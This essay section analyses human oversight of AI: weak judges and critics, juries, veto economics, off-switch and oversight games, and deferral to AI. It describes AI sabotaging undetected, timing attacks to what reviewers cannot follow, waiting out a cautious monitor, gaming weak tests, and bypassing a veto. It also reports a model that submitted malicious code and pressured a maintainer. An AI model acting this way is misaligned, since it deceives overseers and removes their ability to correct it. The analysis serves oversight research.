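In an experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), as described by Kenton and colleagues, solutions became more accurate even as the critic learned to win with spurious objections. The experiment used a similar design on easier mathematics problems, with the models' private reasoning cut short to make the problems harder for them. Both can happen under the reward formula. If critiques lower the approval rate to 30% for right answers and 10% for wrong ones, most right answers are rejected, but a right answer is still three times as likely to be approved as a wrong one. The solver can therefore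 keep improving, although the judge's verdicts would be useless for deciding which solutions to use.

It is unclear whether the critic has to learn at all. Gould and colleagues (2026) imitated training by repeatedly selecting the best of many attempts, and found improving the critic in this way added little. But Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs with a fixed critic did no better than the judge alone, which suggests the critic has to adapt along with the solver. The two groups used different methods and models, so their results don't settle the question.

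The judge also seems to have limited the results. Kenton and colleagues' critic learned to label solutions as right or wrong accurately when they trained it on known answers, but it made slow progress when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. All of these results come from problems with checkable answers. On a matter of taste or policy, a judge may find it much harder to tell a sound objection from a merely persuasive one.

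### Juries with different weaknesses

Using several judges could reduce the reward for exploiting a blind spot. Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) argue on theoretical grounds that a judge's systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and that a varied jury could reduce this risk. According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris, Witte and Akata also predict that a majority vote will preserve any error that most jurors share.

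The bluffing example shows why variety among judges matters. The table gives the average reward when three judges decide independently and then vote. "Different blind spots" means that the bluff fools one judge 90% of the time and the other two only 30% of the time, the same rate as any other wrong answer.

| Who judges | Honest attempt | Bluff |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| Three judges, same blind spot | 0.56 | 0.97 |
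| Three judges, different blind spots | 0.56 | 0.47 |

Using three judges with the same blind spot rewards the bluff even more than using one. If their blind spots differ, honest attempts are rewarded more than the bluff, but only until the system produces a bluff that fools two of the judges at once. Further training makes that more likely.

Varied AI judges may be hard to find. *SLMJury* (2026) tested all ten three-member juries from a pool of five small language models. The best jury was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points more than the best single judge, because the top models shared most of their mistakes. But the study measured accuracy on ordinary answers, and a jury that barely improves that accuracy could still reject an answer that training had tuned to one judge's weakness. Carro and colleagues' experiment with voting judges, described earlier, doesn't test this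 either, since its debaters did not train against the jury.

### When to leave the human verdict out

If a reliable check exists, such as a proof checker or a thorough set of tests, adding a weak human verdict can make training worse. Suppose the reward in the bluffing example is the average of a perfect test and the judge's verdict. The bluff fails the test but still earns 0.45 because of the judge's verdict. Honest attempts earn more on average if the system gets the question right at least 43% of the time, but less on harder questions. If the system is right 40% of the time, for example, an honest attempt earns an average of 0.43, so training rewards bluffing more. With the test alone, the honest attempt would earn an average of 0.40 and the bluff would earn zero.

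The check has to be thorough, because an incomplete check is also a weak judge. Wen and colleagues trained a programming model using two real tests for each program, and the model learned to pass simple tests instead of writing correct programs.

Without a reliable check, leaving the verdict out means not training on that task. This is equivalent to plain deference, because the system keeps answering as it did before. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, skipping the training would have sacrificed almost no correctness and kept the answers easier for people to evaluate. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, skipping it would have missed a real improvement, because the weak judge's verdicts helped at first and only later did harm. Developers could use such verdicts for a limited time and stop when accuracy falls on a small set of questions that experts have answered carefully. These two studies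 give only indirect guidance, since neither was designed to compare training with and without a person's own verdicts.

Leaving people out also loses information, because a test can show that a program works but not whether its users wanted something else. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues point out that human judgments enter at every stage of training, from choosing the data to auditing the finished system. They want to make these judgments more reliable, and list biased judgment, conflicting values, limited attention and limited expertise among the obstacles.

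Developers can sometimes keep this information without rewarding bluffs. They could count a person's approval only for answers that have passed the tests, so that a wrong but persuasive answer gets no reward. They could also reserve some judges whose verdicts are never used as rewards. A system has less opportunity to learn these judges' weaknesses, so their verdicts can help reveal when the other judges' approval has stopped tracking the truth. But Wen and colleagues' evaluators had no part in the training either, and the trained models still misled them. The reserved judges therefore need more time, better tools or different weaknesses from the judges whose verdicts supply the reward.

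## When the system may not be trying to be right: what a human veto is worth

Most of the comparisons with plain deference so far assume that the AI has the same goal as its reviewer and that its errors are unintentional. If so, an AI that gets 1% of test cases wrong will get about 1% of similar cases wrong in use, and its future mistakes will resemble its past ones. The *JAMA* essay's case against doctors correcting AI makes the same assumptions. But an AI with a different goal could answer thousands of test questions correctly and then deliberately do something harmful that its accuracy record gave no reason to expect.

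### The price of a veto

The earlier reviewer who fixed 40 errors and introduced 45 adds five errors per 1,000 decisions. Suppose the AI also sabotages one decision in 10,000, and the reviewer stops 30% of the sabotage. Over 10,000 decisions, review adds 50 ordinary errors and prevents 0.3 acts of sabotage on average. It is worth having if one act of sabotage does more harm than 50/0.3, or about 167, ordinary errors. In general,

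break-even harm = extra errors per decision / (sabotage rate × share of sabotage stopped)

| Change | Extra errors per 1,000 | Sabotage rate | Share stopped | Break-even harm, in ordinary errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 5 | 1 in 10,000 | 30% | 167 |
| Fewer bad overrides | 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 30% | 33 |
| More frequent sabotage | 5 | 1 in 1,000 | 30% | 17 |
| Rarer sabotage | 5 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 30% | 16,667 |
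| Better detection | 5 | 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 56 |
| Worse detection | 5 | 1 in 10,000 | 3% | 1,667 |

Whether 167 ordinary errors is a lot depends on how much harm each one does. A stolen customer database is much worse than 167 misfiled emails, but few acts of sabotage in a hospital would be worse than 167 missed cancers.

An organisation can measure the extra errors, but it can't easily measure the sabotage rate. If an AI commits no sabotage in 10,000 test cases, the true rate could still be as high as about three in 10,000. Even that limit assumes the AI behaves the same way in tests as in use. If it can recognise a test, more testing doesn't help. Reasonable people could therefore disagree about the sabotage rate by a factor of a thousand, and their break-even points would differ by the same factor.

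If the worst outcome is a permanent loss of control over the system, the harm could be so large that almost any safeguard would be worth having, including almost any human reviewer. It therefore makes more sense to compare the reviewer with other ways to spend the money, such as cutting the system off from the internet or having a second AI monitor it.

### When the system can choose its moment

A deceptive system can make the reviewer's average catch rate misleading. Suppose a reviewer would stop 60% of sabotage in half of all cases and none in the other half, where the work is too complex to follow. The reviewer would stop 30% of sabotage overall if the AI chose cases at random, but none if the AI knew which cases the reviewer couldn't follow and sabotaged only those. The most complex cases may also be the ones where sabotage does the most harm.

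In Wen and colleagues' experiments, ordinary training lowered the rate at which evaluators caught errors, even without any intent to deceive. A system that was trying to deceive them might lower it further. But a system that expects a reviewer to catch it may not attempt sabotage at all, and the veto would then be valuable even if the reviewer never used it.

In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. A human reviewer stopped the change, and the institute says no harm resulted. The case shows that a person can stop an attack by a very capable system, but we can't estimate from one success how often reviewers would miss such attacks.

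### Why an AI might accept a veto

A veto also has no value if the system can bypass it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked when an AI would have a reason to leave its off switch working. In their model, an AI is considering an action and has three options:

- act at once, which bypasses the person;
- propose the action and wait, so that the person can allow it or switch the AI off;
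- switch itself off, which is worth zero.

The AI wants whatever is best for the person but isn't sure what that is. For example, it might believe an action has an 80% chance of being worth 10 to the person and a 20% chance of being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 4 on average. If the AI waits for the person's decision, and the person always knows which case applies, they allow the action when it is good and block it when it is bad, which is worth 8 on average. An AI that shares the person's goal therefore prefers to wait.

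If the person sometimes makes mistakes, waiting is better only if they judge correctly more than two-thirds of the time. If the AI instead assigns a 98% probability to the action being good, the person has to be right more than 96% of the time. This is the earlier condition on the catch rate and the false-override rate, with each mistake weighted by how bad it is, from the AI's point of view.

When the AI's uncertainty about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that

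benefit of waiting = σ² × (average responsiveness of the person) − |μ| × (chance that the person overrules the AI's best guess)

Responsiveness measures how much the person's chance of allowing an action rises as the action's value rises. The second term is the AI's expected loss if something unrelated to the action's value, such as a lightning strike, sometimes reversed the AI's choice. The AI has a reason to wait when it is very uncertain and the person's decisions track the action's value. The paper's counterexample is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car knows what it should do and the toddler can't judge its driving, so the car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

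Designers can't solve this by making the AI as uncertain as possible, because it would then be bad at choosing which action to propose. In the paper's simulations, the loss from poor choices grew with the number of actions available to the AI. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and shows that the AI's choice depends on only five statistics.

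The off-switch game explains why a well-meaning AI might accept a veto, but not why an AI with other goals would. It also assumes that the person knows everything relevant that the AI knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and finds that even a well-meaning AI will sometimes bypass a perfectly rational person.

In their example, a person wants to delete some files. The person knows whether their computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, while the AI knows whether the deletion code is old or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and the table gives the value of running the code in each.

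| | Old code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the person should refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average value of 1. If the AI runs old code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average rises to 1.75. Garber and colleagues also prove that when the person knows nothing useful that the AI lacks, there is always a best strategy in which the AI never asks. The shared-clue model gave the same result.

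Someone watching this AI run old code without permission couldn't tell whether it was being helpful or hostile. A designer who wants a veto that always works would have to make the AI ask every time, which in this example would give up 0.75 of the average value. Garber and colleagues also show that seemingly obvious ways to make an AI defer more, such as giving the person more information, can make it defer less.

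### What obedience costs

A person who can give orders has more power than one who can only press an off switch. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a robot that takes orders from someone who knows what they want but sometimes orders the wrong thing. A robot that always obeys can do no better than its orders. A robot that instead learns the person's preferences from their orders, using an accurate model of the person, does at least as well on average, and better if the person makes mistakes. The more mistakes the person makes, the larger this advantage eventually becomes, although mistakes slow the robot's learning.

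This advantage can disappear if the robot's model leaves out something the person cares about. Suppose a delivery robot's model covers speed and battery use but not noise. Its owner keeps ordering it to take a longer route at night to avoid waking the neighbours. Because that route is slower and uses more power, the robot treats the orders as mistakes and takes the short one. In Milli and colleagues' simulations, robots whose models lacked relevant features disobeyed more often than they should have, and sometimes did worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots whose models included irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary but still did better than one that always obeyed, so including too many features is safer than including too few.

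The paper also gives the robot a way to detect the problem. For an initial period, the robot obeys every order and checks how often it would have chosen the same action after learning from that order alone. If its model is complete, its choice should nearly always match the order. If the two often differ, the robot keeps obeying.

The same problem can affect experiments on human review. If a reviewer overrides an AI because of a value that the reference answers leave out, the researchers count the override as an error. A low accuracy score may then partly reflect what the researchers chose to measure.

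### An overseer who can only recognise danger

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models an AI that makes a series of decisions. At each step, the AI chooses whether to act or ask, and at the same time a person chooses whether to trust it or oversee it. The person can change the AI's action only if the AI asks and the person is overseeing.

Overman and Bayati's main theorem gives conditions under which the person never loses when the AI benefits from acting instead of asking. The simplest way to meet them is to give the AI and the person the same reward, from which the conclusion follows immediately. Overman and Bayati present the conditions as a specification for designers, so the theorem doesn't show that existing systems meet them. The person can't intervene unless the AI asks, so a deceptive AI could avoid intervention by never asking.

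The experiments are more informative about weak overseers. In one, the researchers trained an agent to cross a grid by the most efficient paths, then put lava across those paths. The simulated overseer didn't know where the agent was going. When the agent asked for help, the overseer picked a random move that avoided lava. After training, the agent asked for help on about 28% of steps, mostly near lava, and reached its goal without touching the lava.

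In a second experiment, an AI assistant carried out tasks with unclear instructions, such as giving guests access to a smart lock. It learned to ask at 99.4% of risky points and 3.9% of safe ones. Another language model played the overseer, and the training rewards depended on which points the researchers had labelled risky. The experiment therefore shows that two models can learn to coordinate, but not that people would recognise the risks.

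### Stopping without substituting

An overseer who can spot danger but doesn't know the best action should perhaps be able to stop or delay a decision, but not replace it with their own. A mistaken veto then causes a delay instead of a wrong answer.

The reviewer in the starting case objects to 85 of every 1,000 decisions, 40 wrong and 45 right. If the reviewer can only block decisions, those 85 cases are left undecided. Review is then worthwhile even without sabotage if leaving a case undecided does less than 47% (40/85) as much harm as deciding it wrongly. If the two are equally harmful, the harm sabotage must do for review to break even rises from 167 ordinary errors to 1,500.

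One-sided powers such as a veto, like waiting for more evidence, work only when delay does little harm. A bail judge who blocks a release keeps the defendant in jail, so stopping the decision has the same effect as making the opposite one. A veto also can't correct an omission. If an AI finds a security flaw and leaves it out of its report, the reviewer has nothing to veto.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, turn this kind of power into a procedure for several weak overseers:

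1. A strong AI proposes several actions and scores how useful each one is. One of them is a safe default, such as doing nothing.
2. Each weaker overseer scores every action. An action's penalty is the total difference between its scores and the default's.
3. The system chooses the action with the highest value of usefulness − λ × penalty, where λ controls how cautious the system is.
4. The system learns whether the action was harmful. It raises λ if so and lowers it slightly if not.

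With a target of 5% harmful actions, a harmful action raises λ 19 times as much as a harmless one lowers it. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run share of harmful actions can't exceed the target, even if an adversary chooses the situations. The proof assumes that the default is harmless and that the system receives feedback on each harm.

The experiment tested the method on 300 real software problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three fixes for each, using different amounts of effort. The lowest-effort fix was the default. About half the time, the model had instructions to hide a security hole in the highest-effort fix. The overseers were ten copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, and each saw the proposed fix and four random files from the project.

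The last column, calculated from the paper's results, shows what would happen if the system ignored the overseers and chose at random between the default and the highest-effort fix, with the odds set to let through the same amount of sabotage.

| Setting | Sabotaged fixes used | Problems solved | Solved by random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the default | 0% | 12.0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% | 13.5% |
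| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% | 18.5% |
| No oversight | 55.0% | 29.0% | 29.0% |

The method kept sabotage near or below its target. But at the three targets shown, it solved only about one to four more of the 300 problems than random choice would have, which could be luck. The overseers therefore seem to have contributed little, and most of the protection came from the safe default and from learning afterwards which fixes contained sabotage.

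In practice, nobody may discover a hidden security hole for months, if ever. Overman and Bayati report that their guarantee holds under moderate delays and random errors in this feedback, but say the method is not well suited to extremely rare catastrophes. If sabotage happens once in 10,000 decisions, the system can lower λ over thousands of harmless decisions before the first attack. A patient attacker could exploit this by behaving well until λ has fallen.

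### Reasons that aren't about accuracy

People may want a human to decide even when the AI is more accurate and completely honest, because some decisions depend on values as well as facts. An AI may predict correctly which patients will benefit most from a scarce treatment, but that doesn't settle whether the treatment should go to them or to the sickest. Gaube and colleagues include judgments about justice and fairness among an overseer's tasks for this reason.

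Consent is another reason for a human veto. A patient can refuse an operation even if the AI is right that it would extend their life, because the choice belongs to the patient. But this reason applies only to the person the decision affects, not to a doctor or an official who would overrule the AI on that person's behalf.

Accountability requires someone who can explain a decision, correct it and answer for it, but that person doesn't have to approve every case. Gaube and colleagues distinguish checking individual outputs from monitoring the whole system and enforcing rules. A hospital could let the AI's individual diagnoses stand and make a safety officer responsible for monitoring its results, with the power to have the AI retrained or withdrawn. This would keep someone accountable without the errors that come from case-by-case overrides.

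### The legal duty

The law may also require human oversight. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or policing, to design them so that people can oversee them, including by disregarding or reversing an output or stopping the system. The article says that overseers should be aware of the tendency to over-rely on a system. It doesn't set a minimum catch rate or require that human involvement improve decisions.

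These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them that summer. The Council gave the changes final approval at the end of June (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The new deadline for eight listed categories of high-risk use is 2 December 2027, and the human oversight duties themselves haven't changed (Mills, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, 2026). The remaining high-risk systems have until August 2028. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, who thinks the act demands too much of high-risk systems, called the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026).

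### When required oversight protects a bad system

Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, argues that oversight rules can do harm. He surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people are unable to do what the policies ask. The policies then give governments cover to use faulty and controversial algorithms without fixing the underlying problems. According to Hindi (2025), in *Green*, he also points out that overseers often have many cases and little time.

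A version of the sabotage calculation shows how this could happen. A reviewer who stops 30% of sabotage reduces successful acts from 1 to 0.7 per 10,000 decisions. But if the organisation relies on the reviewer and tests its systems less, so that attempts double to 2 per 10,000, then 1.4 succeed, which is worse than having no reviewer. The reviewer does more harm than good if relying on them increases attempts by more than about 43%.

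A survey of policies can't show how often this happens, because it doesn't identify the algorithms governments would have abandoned without the promise of human review. Green's argument is strongest against oversight meant to catch errors. It applies less to oversight meant to secure consent, since a patient can refuse treatment without being able to find a fault in the AI's reasoning. Oversight meant to provide accountability risks creating the illusion of control described earlier.

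### What would justify deferring to AI

Redwood Research works on controlling AI systems that may be trying to subvert their overseers. Its essay *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* considers what would have to be true before people could stop checking AI systems almost entirely. Deferring here means letting AI systems do nearly all the work of developing safer successors, managing other risks and making strategic decisions. The essay argues that people will face pressure to defer because checking every decision will become too slow, and that sufficiently capable systems will eventually be impossible to control.

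The essay sets two main conditions. First, the systems must not be *scheming*, which means secretly working towards their own goals while appearing to cooperate. Second, they must be willing and able to do good work on open-ended problems where people can't check the results. High accuracy on questions with known answers doesn't show that either condition is met. The essay recommends deferring to systems only slightly more capable than the work requires, because more capable ones are more likely to scheme and harder to oversee.

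The essay's author hopes that the first trustworthy systems will make their successors more trustworthy. Given a good start and about a month's lead over outside dangers, the author tentatively gives these systems a more than 90% chance of managing the risks. This is a personal judgment, and the essay mostly assumes that developers have already dealt with scheming and anything else that makes behavioural tests misleading. These problems make the sabotage rate hard to estimate, so the essay focuses more on what people would need to know than on how they could find it out.

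The essay also discusses deferring to AI on some tasks and keeping control of others, which organisations could do much sooner. A company could accept an AI's answers where it will soon learn whether they were right and no single answer can do much damage. It could still require human approval before the AI deletes records, transfers large sums or changes its own safeguards, since a needless delay usually does far less harm than an act nobody can undo.
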